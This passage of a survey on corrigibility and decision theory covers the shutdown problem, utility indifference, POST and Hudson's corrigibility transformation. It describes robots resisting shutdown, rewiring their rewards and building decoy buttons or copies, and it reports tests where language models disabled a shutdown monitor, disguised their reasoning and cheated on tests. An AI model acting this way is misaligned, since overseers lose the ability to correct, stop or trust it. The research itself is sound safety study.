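The robot example shows how much depends on costs. Suppose the robot can stay on only by harming someone. In the theorem about average reward, any one-off cost is negligible, because the robot has an unlimited future in which to make up for it. So let the harm reduce the value of every later step by c, on the same scale from 0 to 1. The share of goals that favour staying on is then

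(1 − c) − (1 − c⁴)/4.

This is 75% when c is zero, about 50% when c is 0.25, and about 27% when c is 0.5. A robot that doesn't care about people at all has a c of zero, but we can't determine from a count over random rewards whether we have built such a robot.

Some people expect the drawbacks of gaining resources to shrink as AI becomes more capable, since a superintelligence could gain them with little effort. Gallow replies that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming the drawbacks are small means assuming something about the agent's desires. This reply is correct about harm to others but less convincing about effort and the risk of failure, which greater ability can reduce for almost any goal.

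Tarsney observes that the exact share hardly matters to anyone worried about catastrophe, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be alarming. That is a fair response to a dispute over whether the figure is 75% or 57%. But both figures come from treating every shuffle of the rewards as equally likely, and the chance that a real system will seek power depends on which goals its training rules out.

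## Corrigibility: impossibility proofs and remedies in preference theory

Designers can choose a useful goal for a robot and add preferences meant to stop it from caring about its off switch. Several proofs show how such attempts fail, and each proposed remedy drops an assumption used in some of the proofs.

### Paying the robot to be indifferent

Soares and colleagues model a robot that acts before and after a possible button press. They combine two utility functions, U_N, which covers ordinary work, and U_S, which rewards shutting down. In the simplest design, the robot maximises U_S if someone presses the button and U_N otherwise.

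The two functions then need a common scale. Suppose a press is 50% likely, ordinary work is worth 10, and shutting down after a press is worth 2. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If the robot can cut the chance of a press to 10% by giving up 1 unit of work, interfering is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3. Raising the value of shutdown to 30 creates the opposite problem, because the robot will then give up work to bring about a press. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems arise in general, and they warn that a robot unable to reach the button might do harm to provoke someone into pressing it. Valuing shutdown at 10 removes both incentives, but only until the robot's prospects change. If it won the lottery, for example, it would again have a reason to avoid shutdown.

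Utility indifference, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, keeps the two cases balanced. In the version that Soares and colleagues examine, the robot gets U_S plus a correction after a press. If its first action was a, the correction is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

This correction adds the utility the robot would have expected from its work without a press, and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Its expected utility is now E[U_N | no press; a] whether or not a press comes, so it will give up nothing to change the chance of one. After a press, the robot can no longer affect the correction, so it maximises U_S by shutting down.

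Soares and colleagues then give two counterexamples to their own construction. In one, the robot writes software to control heavy machinery. Suppose it can do 10 units of ordinary work if it includes a feature that halts the machinery when the button is pressed. Leaving that feature out saves a little effort and raises the work to 10.01 units, but lowers U_S after a press from 0 to −1,000. The correction adds 10 for the safe software and 1,010.01 for the unsafe software, so even after a press the robot's totals are 10 and 10.01. The robot therefore won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop when the button is pressed.

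The correction subtracts U_S, so it grows as the shutdown gets worse. *Utility indifference*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, raises the same suspicion about an earlier form of the correction and credits Yudkowsky and Fallenstein with the argument against that form. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's version avoids the machinery problem but makes an agent act as if it had false beliefs, and so take bad gambles.

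The other counterexample is a coin toss that gives the robot 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If the robot only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Given that the button hasn't been pressed, the coin must then have landed heads, so the robot expects 10. It therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect how the coin lands.

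The robot makes this mistake because it observes a variable it should have set. If we set the button to unpressed by intervention, the coin is still fair and the arm is worth 5, no better than watching. Soares and colleagues compare the behaviour to evidential decision theory and suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix it. They expect the machinery problem to be harder, because the method works by compensating the robot for what it loses. They also don't know how much of its resources a robot should devote to staying responsive to shutdown. A robot that put this above everything else might waste its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

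### Thornley's theorems

These results concern agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, assumes less. His robot can leave the button alone, in which case it expects a press with probability y. It can also try to prevent a press, lowering the probability to x, or try to cause one, raising it to z. These actions affect only the chance of a press. The robot meets six conditions:

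1. Its preference between two lotteries does not depend on which others are available.
2. It looks at least one step ahead to work out which lottery each action leads to.
3. It is indifferent between trajectories, meaning full sequences of states and actions, that differ only in whether it tried to prevent a press, tried to cause one or left the button alone.
4. It does not care about shifts of probability between lotteries that it finds equally good.
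5. Its preferences are transitive.
6. It prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

Completeness is not on the list. Let "Unpressed" be the lottery the robot expects if nobody presses the button and "Pressed" the one it expects after a press. Strictly, each lottery has three versions, because trajectories record what the robot did. Conditions 3 and 4 make the robot indifferent between the versions, and transitivity lets us substitute one for another. By condition 2, its options are equivalent to

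Prevent: (1 − x)·Unpressed + x·Pressed

Leave: (1 − y)·Unpressed + y·Pressed

Cause: (1 − z)·Unpressed + z·Pressed

Since x < y < z, Prevent has the highest chance of Unpressed. If the robot prefers Unpressed to Pressed, condition 6 implies that it prefers Prevent to the other two options. Thornley assumes that an agent never takes an action when it strictly prefers another, so this robot tries to prevent the press. By the same reasoning, a robot that prefers Pressed tries to cause the press.

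The proof depends equally on Conditions 3 and 6. An agent that violated Condition 6 could hardly act sensibly under risk, but Condition 3 is easier to question. It makes "still on after tampering" as good as "still on without tampering".

Dropping condition 3 penalizes tampering but may not prevent it. Suppose staying on is worth 10 to the robot, being off is worth 0, and tampering cuts the chance that the button is pressed from 40% to 10%. Tampering then gains the robot 0.3 × 10 = 3. A dislike of tampering worth 2 won't stop it, but a dislike worth 4 will. If staying on is worth 20 instead, tampering gains the robot 6, and a dislike worth 4 is no longer enough.

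Thornley argues from completeness that a useful robot will usually have a preference about the button, which the theorem doesn't show. For example, a research robot might be able to discover between zero and five facts, in either a short run or a long one, and prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it has no preference between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, completeness implies that it is indifferent between them. By transitivity, it must then prefer a short run with four facts to the long run with two. The robot can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairings.

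His remaining theorem is about patience. Suppose the robot would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't care whether it gets an extra day with no discoveries before shutdown. It would then give up all 50 of today's discoveries to stay on and make 101 tomorrow. More patient robots would give up more, so Thornley concludes that we can't rely on robots leaving the button alone just because tampering with it would mean fewer discoveries today. This theorem also assumes completeness.

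### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley's remedy is to drop completeness. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A robot with these preferences still prefers five facts to four when the runs are equally long, but it has no preference between runs of different lengths.

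Complete and transitive preferences could not have this pattern. A long run with two facts would tie with short runs of both three and four facts, making three facts as good as four. POST therefore needs preferential gaps, and it would be a poor design if every agent with gaps could be exploited. Petersen's choice rule avoids this problem in many cases. His limit on trammelling is also relevant, because trajectories fall into classes by length, with comparisons only within each class.

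POST concerns trajectories, but a robot deciding about its button faces lotteries over trajectories of different lengths. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a property he calls Neutrality+. Roughly, the agent maximises expected utility as if its actions couldn't change the probability of each trajectory length, like a person who is certain they can't affect their chance of dying at any given moment.

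| | One-day run | Three-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 8 facts (60% likely) | 24 facts (40% likely) |
| Disable it first | 7 facts (10% likely) | 23 facts (90% likely) |

In this example an ordinary maximiser disables the button, because it expects 21.4 facts if it does and 14.4 if it doesn't. A neutral robot ignores the change in probabilities and leaves the button alone, because disabling it would lose one fact at either run length. Any loss from tampering, however small, is now enough to deter it, whereas the loss gave too little protection when preferences were complete. *Towards shutdownable agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) defines a related property, Neutrality, as never giving anything up to shift probability between run lengths.

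This protection has gaps. If tampering doesn't reduce the number of facts the robot learns, neutrality gives it no reason to avoid tampering. Tampering may also help the robot learn more for some reason other than running longer. Suppose disabling the button frees a processor, which raises the three-day total from 23 to 30 facts. With equal weight on the two lengths, leaving the button alone averages 16 facts and disabling it averages 18.5. The robot then disables the button even though it doesn't care how long it runs.

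### What a request changes

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that nobody has asked Thornley's robot to shut down, and a theorem about what an agent wants before a request may not describe what it wants afterwards. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something foul it has picked up on a walk, but prefers to drop it once he tells it to.

Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step in which a human may request shutdown, and the request changes the robot's beliefs. In the example where the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, people might ask it to stop in 90% of the cases where the action is bad and 10% of those where it is good. After a request, the probability that the action is bad is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or about 86%, and the value of acting falls from +2 to about −7. All six of Thornley's conditions can still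 hold, but the robot now prefers Pressed to Unpressed, so by Thornley's theorem it will try to get the button pressed. Thornley counts that as a failure, but Thorstad sees no harm in an agent encouraging its own shutdown when the alternative is a catastrophe.

The request also changes the histories that the robot ranks. Preventing a press after a request is disobedience, but preventing one when nobody has asked may not be. A robot that cares about respecting human wishes will distinguish between these histories and so violate condition 3.

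Thornley's 2024 paper argues that if designers punish a robot in training whenever it blocks the shutdown button, it might learn to avoid only the methods they punished. It could still mislead people, build a decoy button, or create copies of itself that ignore the real one. Its aversion to tampering could also be strong enough for every case in training but too weak for an unusually large opportunity later. Thorstad replies that designers need to train this specific aversion only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and to ignore requests to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but isn't a danger to him.

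Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't by itself show that catastrophic resistance is likely. However, his alternative works only if the robot's goals are at least partly right. If the robot assigns +10 to something that humans assign −10, it can learn from a request that people are unhappy, but this doesn't change how much it values acting. A shutdown button is most useful for this sort of robot.

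Thorstad also argues that POST makes agents less useful. In his example, an agent in a small grid has two moves to collect coins, and can gain three more by stepping on a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent often learns to step on the button and collect both coins. A fully neutral agent chooses at random between the long run and the short run, however many coins the long run offers. He compares this agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not having paid their taxes, whether or not they are jailed for evasion.

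In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) argue that preferences between runs of the same length are enough for an agent to pursue goals effectively. Cullen and colleagues accordingly measure usefulness as the agent's score divided by the best possible score for a run of the same length. Thorstad notes that they know this differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

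In the coin example, the agent can get the extra coins only by delaying its own shutdown, so giving them up is the intended effect of POST. The objection is stronger where trajectories can end in other ways. If a flat battery counts as the end of a trajectory, a neutral robot won't give up anything to recharge. If only shutdown ends a trajectory, a flat battery just means a long stretch with no results, and the robot has good reason to recharge. How much the agent loses under POST therefore depends partly on what the designers count as the end of a trajectory.

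### Rewriting the reward

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) presents a broader impossibility result, that no agent that maximises a single stream of reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment of a certain kind. These environments are Markov decision processes in which the agent may be unsure what state it is in. In each one, an OFF action leads to a state with zero reward for ever, and a REWIRE action replaces all later rewards with a constant r, which is more than twice the highest ordinary reward, M. Each also has catastrophic states that humans consider bad but that the reward function scores as positive.

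The proof has three parts. Shutting down is worth 0, so the agent refuses whenever carrying on is worth more. Rewiring is worth r/(1 − γ), and ordinary behaviour can earn at most M/(1 − γ), so the agent rewires. Nayebi then adds a state worth r/2 that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe, and argues that an optimal agent will go through the catastrophe to reach it.

Rewiring beats ordinary behaviour whenever r exceeds M. The factor of two ensures that r/2 also exceeds M, which the catastrophe argument needs. But an agent that could rewire would do that instead of taking the detour, since rewiring yields more reward, so the catastrophe argument applies only where REWIRE is unavailable. If r is less than M, the incentive to rewire can vanish. With M = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent can get a total reward of up to 10 through ordinary behaviour. Rewiring yields 30 if r is 3, but only 5 if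 r is 0.5.

A designer who knew r could also penalise rewiring, provided the penalty arrived before the rewrite took effect. With r = 3, the rewards after the first step are worth 27, so a penalty above 17 would deter an agent that could otherwise earn 10. But the result covers environments with any r above 2M, and a large enough r outweighs any fixed penalty.

All of this assumes that the agent counts rewritten rewards as success. An agent that judged the future by its original reward function would see nothing to gain from rewiring, and might try to prevent it, by the argument for goal preservation. The tampering result and the goal-preservation argument therefore lead to opposite predictions. Which one applies depends on whether the agent's goal is to receive a signal or to bring about certain states of the world.

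Designers can also avoid the part of the proof about OFF by adding the light from the earlier Markov reward example. They could then make every reward after a press negative until the robot shuts down, and the robot would obey unless it could rewire.

As a remedy, Nayebi gives the agent five utilities in order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. In the one-step version, the agent can act, wait for a human to decide, or switch itself off. The deference utility is +1 for waiting and −1 for each of the other two options.

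Nayebi's agent maximises a weighted sum. Nayebi calls this combination lexicographic, although the word normally means that no gain in a lower priority can make up for any loss in a higher one. Suppose the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.01, and task utility ranges from −10 to 10. Waiting gains the agent 2 in deference. The most it could lose by waiting is 1.9 (1.2 in truthfulness, 0.5 in irreversible effects and 0.2 in the task), so it waits.

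The remedy works because the task utility is bounded and the game has no action for rewriting the utilities. The rules also guarantee that the agent stops when the human tells it to. Avoiding scalar rewards can't be why it works, since a weighted sum is still a single number. With truly lexicographic preferences, no amount of task reward could outweigh a higher priority, but such preferences would violate continuity, the axiom for which nobody has found a money pump.

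Here too, a patient agent acting over many steps might disobey once to secure more reward later, including reward for deference. Nayebi's proof requires that the loss from disobeying now exceed any possible later gain. Raising the weight on deference increases both the loss and the possible gain, and when the discount factor γ is 1/2 or more, no weight is large enough. Nayebi suggests capping rewards in that case. An agent that doesn't meet the proof's requirement might still obey, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

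### Rewarding the robot as if it had refused

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives a recipe for turning almost any goal into a corrigible one. It begins with a surprising step, which is to let the robot refuse shutdown and other updates at no cost. Once refusing is free, the robot has no reason to pay for any other way of preventing them. Hudson then replaces the robot's reward for an action a with

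Q(a, refuse) + δ if it accepts updates, and Q(a, refuse) if it refuses them.

Q(a, refuse) is the predicted total reward, under the original goal, if the robot takes action a, refuses updates and keeps pursuing that goal. The bonus δ is small and positive. The robot maximises only its immediate reward, so it no longer gains from keeping its goal, but that immediate reward still includes a prediction of rewards far into the future.

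Suppose the robot wants to reach a target worth 10, there is a 50% chance of a shutdown request on the way, and a detour to disable such requests costs 2. With a δ of 0.1, its options are:

| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Disable requests first, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Disable requests first, accept shutdown | 8 | 8.1 |
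| Go straight there, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |

The transformed robot goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked. Hudson proves that the method works for every goal that doesn't depend on which goal the robot has, with no loss of performance before the first update request. The performance result assumes that the rest of the world responds to the robot's actions, not its goal. As with POST, the reward discourages the robot from blocking updates only if blocking them requires some sacrifice.

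Like utility indifference, the transformation rewards the robot as if shutdown were not going to happen. But it relies on refusing, which is an action, instead of "no press", which is an observation, and this removes the coin problem. If the robot builds the arm and then refuses to shut down, it still gets nothing if the coin lands tails, so the arm is worth 5.

The transformed goal is also a single scalar reward, which shows how much Nayebi's result depends on its other assumptions. Hudson's robot receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so rewiring comes too late to increase that reward. This works only if Q measures success at the original goal. If Q instead predicted whatever signal a rewired system would deliver, the robot would again have an incentive to rewire.

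The robot also does not need incomplete preferences. Its reward for an action is the same whether or not a press follows, so it never prefers Unpressed to Pressed, and the premise of Thornley's first theorem is false. Hudson objects that POST reduces performance and treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.

Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in a prompt. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the prompt told them only to pass the tests and that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they did so 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated in 92% of cases. The theory predicts this pattern, because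 the transformation changes how an agent responds to correction but not the rest of its goal.

The recipe's first step is risky because, if training fails and the robot keeps its original goal, its designers will have given it the power to veto shutdown freely.

### Which obstacles depend on the description

Most of the obstacles disappear under some other description of outcomes or preferences:

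| Obstacle | Change that removes it |
|---|---|
| The robot builds an arm to avoid bad news | Set the button to "unpressed" instead of conditioning on it |
| A robot that prefers to stay on prevents the press | Let outcomes record tampering or disobedience, and make the dislike of it strong enough |
| A discriminating or patient robot cares about the button | Allow incomplete preferences |
| A reward maximiser rewires itself | Judge the future by the original reward function |

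These changes are easy to make formally, because if the description of an outcome can include anything, Shah's construction gives a utility function for any behaviour, including obedience. Redescribing outcomes can therefore show that corrigible preferences are possible, but not that training will produce them.

The requirement that any new agents an AI creates also be corrigible is harder to remove by redescribing the problem. Hudson's basic reward has the same flaw as utility indifference, because a robot rewarded as if it had refused shutdown gains nothing from building machines that obey shutdown commands. Hudson's extension penalises actions that create incorrigible agents, but assumes a known list of those actions. Nayebi requires every new agent to inherit the five utilities, and shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever misbehave. Thornley's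 definition of a shutdownable agent and Thorstad's version of the problem both omit the requirement.

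## Coherence and power when several agents choose

In most of the proofs so far, only the robot makes decisions. They treat a human's press of the button or a trader's offer as an event with some probability. But real people and other AI systems have their own preferences and may act differently when the robot's options change. Agents with coherent preferences can then lose money as a group, and an agent can do better by giving up an option.

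### Voting in circles

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat own a robot and decide by majority vote whether it runs at full power, stands by or stays off. They value the three settings as follows:

| Owner | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Full power | Standby | Off |
| Ben | Standby | Off | Full power |
| Cat | Off | Full power | Standby |

All three owners have complete and transitive preferences. But Ann and Cat will vote for full power over standby, Ann and Ben for standby over off, and Ben and Cat for off over full power. A technician who charges each owner 0.01 points per change can therefore get a majority to approve switching the robot from full power to off, then to standby, then back to full power, by which time each owner has lost 0.03 points.

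Looking ahead doesn't save them, because Gustafsson's money pump for cyclic preferences also works on the group. The robot starts at full power, and the owners face up to three votes:

1. Pay 0.01 points each to keep full power and end the voting.
2. If that fails, switch to standby and end the voting.
3. If that fails too, switch the robot off or leave it at full power.

Off would win the third vote, so the second vote is effectively between standby and off, and standby would win. That makes the first vote a choice between paying for full power and ending up on standby, so Ann and Cat vote to pay. The owners could have kept full power for free by rejecting every proposal, and all three would gain from a binding agreement to do so. Without one, they end up paying even though each of them is individually coherent.

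### Committees with vetoes

Requiring unanimity does protect them. Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes a committee that changes its pizza only if every member agrees. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares about the other's topping. The committee will trade plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for both, but it won't trade one topping for the other. Its preferences are incomplete, yet nobody can drain its money through a series of trades, because each trade it accepts leaves every member at least as well off, even after fees. If Ann, Ben and Cat each had a veto, they would leave the robot on whatever setting it already had.

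Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options. Each option gets one coordinate per member, and the committee moves only to options at least as high on every coordinate. He also covers preferences that depend on the agent's route. Someone might prefer New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. Wentworth treats "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as separate states, which removes the conflict. Financial markets work similarly, because what a market will trade depends on how wealth is distributed among its participants. Markets are a standard example of something hard to exploit, but in general they have no single utility function.

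As with Shah's construction, the committee argument excludes some behaviour only if something limits how finely we may divide the states.

Vetoes also make a committee miss opportunities. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* separates two standards of efficiency. A group meets the weaker standard if nobody can run a money pump on it, and the stronger one if it also takes every certain gain. One speaker expects a market of competent participants to meet the stronger standard, while the other thinks groups in general meet only the weaker one.

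Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that committee members have reason to bargain away their vetoes, which would make the committee's preferences more complete. Suppose a two-member committee will receive one of two equally likely offers. The first gives member 1 a gain of 3 and member 2 a loss of 1, and the second does the reverse. With vetoes, the committee rejects both. If the members agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects a gain of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, and the committee behaves as if it maximises the sum of their utilities.

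The agreement is harder to reach if the first offer is 90% likely, because accepting both offers would then give member 2 an expected loss of 0.6. The members could instead accept the second offer whenever it comes, and the first with probability q. Both gain on average if q is between 1/27 and 1/3, but member 1 prefers a higher q and member 2 a lower one. The deal also has to be binding, because whichever member loses from the offer that actually comes will want to veto it.

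The pressure towards completeness therefore depends on successful bargaining. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes problems that agents can solve together with better technology from problems that arise because they want different things, and sees no obvious guarantee that more capable agents will resolve the latter. A very capable committee could keep its incomplete preferences because its members can't agree on how to divide the gains from completing them.

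### Exploitation by a predictor

Someone who can predict an agent's choices can also exploit it. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither. A day earlier, the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both people believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right. Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing money, so he loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average.

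Under causal decision theory, he should nevertheless buy, because the money is already in place and he can't change it. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 or neither. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Buying that box seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Once he has chosen it, he realises it is probably empty.

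Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this expected loss into a certain one by adding an earlier choice. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will lose $0.25 on average if the sale goes ahead, and he can't commit himself to buying nothing on Tuesday. He therefore pays the $0.20, even though he would have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

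The example undermines one of the proofs that linked coherence with avoiding loss. In the complete class theorem, each policy has a payoff in each possible state of the world. Here the states are the seller's predictions:

| Policy | Predicted box 1 | Predicted box 2 | Predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Buy box 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Buy neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin and buy a box | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

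Tossing a coin to decide which to buy does better than buying neither in every state, so by the theorem's standard, declining is a dominated policy. But a buyer who can't randomise can avoid an expected loss only by declining. The theorem assumes that the policy doesn't affect which state occurs. This assumption is reasonable when the state is the weather, but not when another agent sets the state by predicting the policy.

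Oesterheld and Conitzer answer the objection that a rational buyer would be unpredictable by arguing that the seller only needs to predict correctly slightly more than half the time. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put in $2.10 instead of $3 and still expect to make about five cents. Anyone with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly by running it. Tossing a coin helps the buyer in the original version, but the seller could watch for coin tosses and empty both boxes if she sees one.

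Defenders of causal decision theory can also accept that its advice changes over time. It changes in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Before the prediction, causal decision theory recommends committing to take only the closed box, and afterwards it recommends taking both. The advice changes because the prediction ends the agent's influence over what is in the closed box. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that no such event separates Monday from Tuesday in their example.

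The buyer would avoid the certain loss if he followed the best plan he could have made on Monday, but he would still buy a box if the seller offered only Tuesday's choice. Another repair gives him several probability distributions and has him judge each option by its lowest expected value under any of them. If one distribution makes box 1 probably empty and another makes box 2 probably empty, he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This buyer avoids the loss because he doesn't maximise expected utility with a single set of probabilities, which is the opposite of what the coherence argument would lead us to expect.

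In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Wolfgang Schwarz defends a version of causal decision theory in which the chosen option must still look best at the moment of choice. Buying either box fails this test, because deciding on one makes the other look better. Buying nothing also fails, because at least one box then looks worth buying. So the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the buyer will resolve his indecision, the buyer profits on average and has no reason to pay on Monday. If she can foresee it, there is no stable answer. Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying neither box is then better than buying one, but he could also accept that rationality gives no guidance.

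Schwarz finds a case from Gallow more worrying. The agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. The predictor has put $0 in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next one and −$100 in the remaining one. An agent who expects to keep box A thinks that B contains $100, so it would rather swap. An agent who expects to swap A for B thinks that A contains −$100, so it is glad to pay for the swap. Causal decision theory therefore recommends swapping whichever box the agent picked, usually for a net loss of $60. Schwarz replies that the predictor has treated causal agents worse, because she puts −$100 in the box an agent picks first if she expects the agent to swap, and $0 if she doesn't. This explains why causal agents lose money, but they still lose it, and a predictor who wants money has good reason to treat them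 this way.

These examples lie between decision theory and game theory. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* argues that decision theory shades into game theory whenever a predictor considers what an agent would do in situations that may never arise. But standard game theory would not reproduce the box seller's advantage. Players in an equilibrium randomise independently, so the seller could guess which box the buyer takes only half the time, and the buyer would gain $0.50 on average. The buyer loses money only if the model includes someone who can predict his choice.

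### When options and information hurt

A lone agent that maximises expected utility never loses by gaining an option, because it can decline to use it. Tarsney extends this to free information. He represents learning something as a chance event followed by the same choice the agent had before. The agent can ignore what it learns, so every lottery available without the information is still available with it. If the robot with the off switch acts without knowing whether the action is good, it has a 60% chance of +10 and a 40% chance of −10, so it expects 2. If it can find out for free, it acts only when the action is good and expects 0.6 × 10 = 6.

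In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz treats games as decision problems in which the outcome depends on what others choose, and says that they need no new decision theory. But in a game, extra options or knowledge can harm an agent, because others may respond to them.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10. Suppose the other driver goes straight with probability p. Swerving then gives an average payoff of −p, and going straight gives (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p. The two are equal when p = 0.1, so in the symmetric equilibrium each driver goes straight 10% of the time and gets −0.1 on average.

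If you visibly remove your steering wheel, the other driver can either swerve and get −1 or crash and get −10, so they swerve and you get 1. More information, on the other hand, can hurt you. If you can see the other driver's move before choosing, and they know it, they will go straight because they know you will then swerve.

| Situation | You | Other driver |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once (symmetric equilibrium) | −0.1 | −0.1 |
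| You visibly give up swerving | 1 | −1 |
| Both give up swerving | −10 | −10 |
| You see their move and they know it | −1 | 1 |
| You see their move and they don't know it | 0.8 | −0.8 |

Tarsney's result about extra options remains true. In his decision trees, the other driver's choice is a chance event whose probabilities can depend on what you did earlier. They swerve with probability 0.9 if you keep your steering wheel, and for certain if you remove it. Removing the wheel leaves you with fewer moves but offers a lottery that keeping it doesn't, a sure win. Neither set of lotteries contains the other, so the theorem doesn't rank the two positions. To conclude that an agent will keep its options open, we must also assume that others won't respond to those options in a way that outweighs their value.

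This matters for shutdown because a robot could seek power by destroying its own ability to back down. It would have fewer moves left, so a measure of power that counts available moves would rate it as weaker. The tactic is dangerous when both sides can use it, since each has reason to commit before the other does. If two drivers were certain to make the same choice, each would swerve, because each gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if both drive straight. But a participant in the discussion of *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* sees no good reason to expect such a strong link between two bargainers' decisions, and so doubts that a policy of making fair demands would work as robustly as Yudkowsky seems to think.

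### POWER for a human and an AI

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) extended Turner and colleagues' POWER to two agents, called H for human and A for AI. In their simplest experiment, both move around a 3 by 3 grid. Each can be in any of nine cells, and they can share a cell, so there are 81 joint states. Every joint state has a random reward between 0 and 1 for each agent. Harris and Suo then proceed in three steps:

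1. H learns the best policy for its reward function while A moves at random.
2. They freeze H's policy, and A learns the best response to it for its own reward function.
3. They repeat this for many pairs of reward functions and average how well each agent does from each joint state.

For H, the resulting measure is

POWER_H(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V_H(s; π_H, π_A) − R_H(s)],

where V_H is the discounted reward that H collects when the two agents follow policies π_H and π_A. The measure for A swaps the roles. The single-agent version used the value of an optimal policy, but H's policy is no longer optimal once A has learned its own.

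When the agents always have identical rewards, they have identical POWER in every state. H benefits more from A's freedom of movement than from its own. H's POWER is 0.9206 when A is in the centre and H is in a corner, compared with 0.9139 when they trade places.

If H and A have independent rewards, H has the most POWER when it is in the centre and A is in a corner. A also has more POWER in the centre, but H's position makes little difference to A's POWER. Across the 81 states, the correlation between their POWERs is about −0.5. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default", because the agents tend to value opposite situations even though their goals are unrelated. They then gave the agents identical rewards with probability β and independent rewards otherwise. The correlation reached zero when β was about 0.2.

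The negative correlation is surprising because neither agent can block the other. It arises because the rewards depend on both agents' positions, so H faces a new set of rewards whenever A moves. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position, H's POWER would depend only on H's position and A's only on A's, so the correlation across the 81 states would be zero. Some dependence is reasonable, since people do care about what AI systems do. But the informal argument gives no reason to assume that a person's reward changes at random with every step the AI takes, so the figure of −0.5 is partly an artifact of the formalism.

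Harris and Suo also used a maze with 31 cells, with and without a rule against sharing a cell. The correlations between the agents' POWERs were:

| Planning horizon | Can share a cell | Can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

With short horizons, the rule made the agents' interests slightly less opposed, because both had less POWER when they stood next to each other. With long horizons, it made their interests more opposed. A had the most POWER where it could trap H in a dead-end corridor, and this advantage appeared fairly abruptly once γ rose above about 0.9. Harris adds that A valued being able to block the corridor, but preferred to keep its own options open rather than actually block it. He compares this to a negotiator's option of committing to a final offer, which can be worth having even if using it would be a mistake.

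### What freezing the human leaves out

Harris and Suo froze H's policy because a direct extension of POWER would need each agent's value in an equilibrium, and a game can have several equilibria. In Chicken, either driver can be the one who swerves, so the value of playing depends on the equilibrium. Freezing H's policy gives a definite value, but it assumes that A knows exactly what H will do and that H never learns that A exists.

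When their procedure is applied to Chicken, the winner depends on whom H first trained against. If that driver swerves half the time, swerving has an expected payoff of −0.5 and going straight has one of −4.5, so H learns to swerve. A then learns to go straight, and gets 1 while H gets −1. If H instead trains against a driver who always swerves, it learns to go straight. A's best response is then to swerve, and H gets 1. Freezing H's policy commits H to what it learned, just as removing its steering wheel would commit it to going straight.

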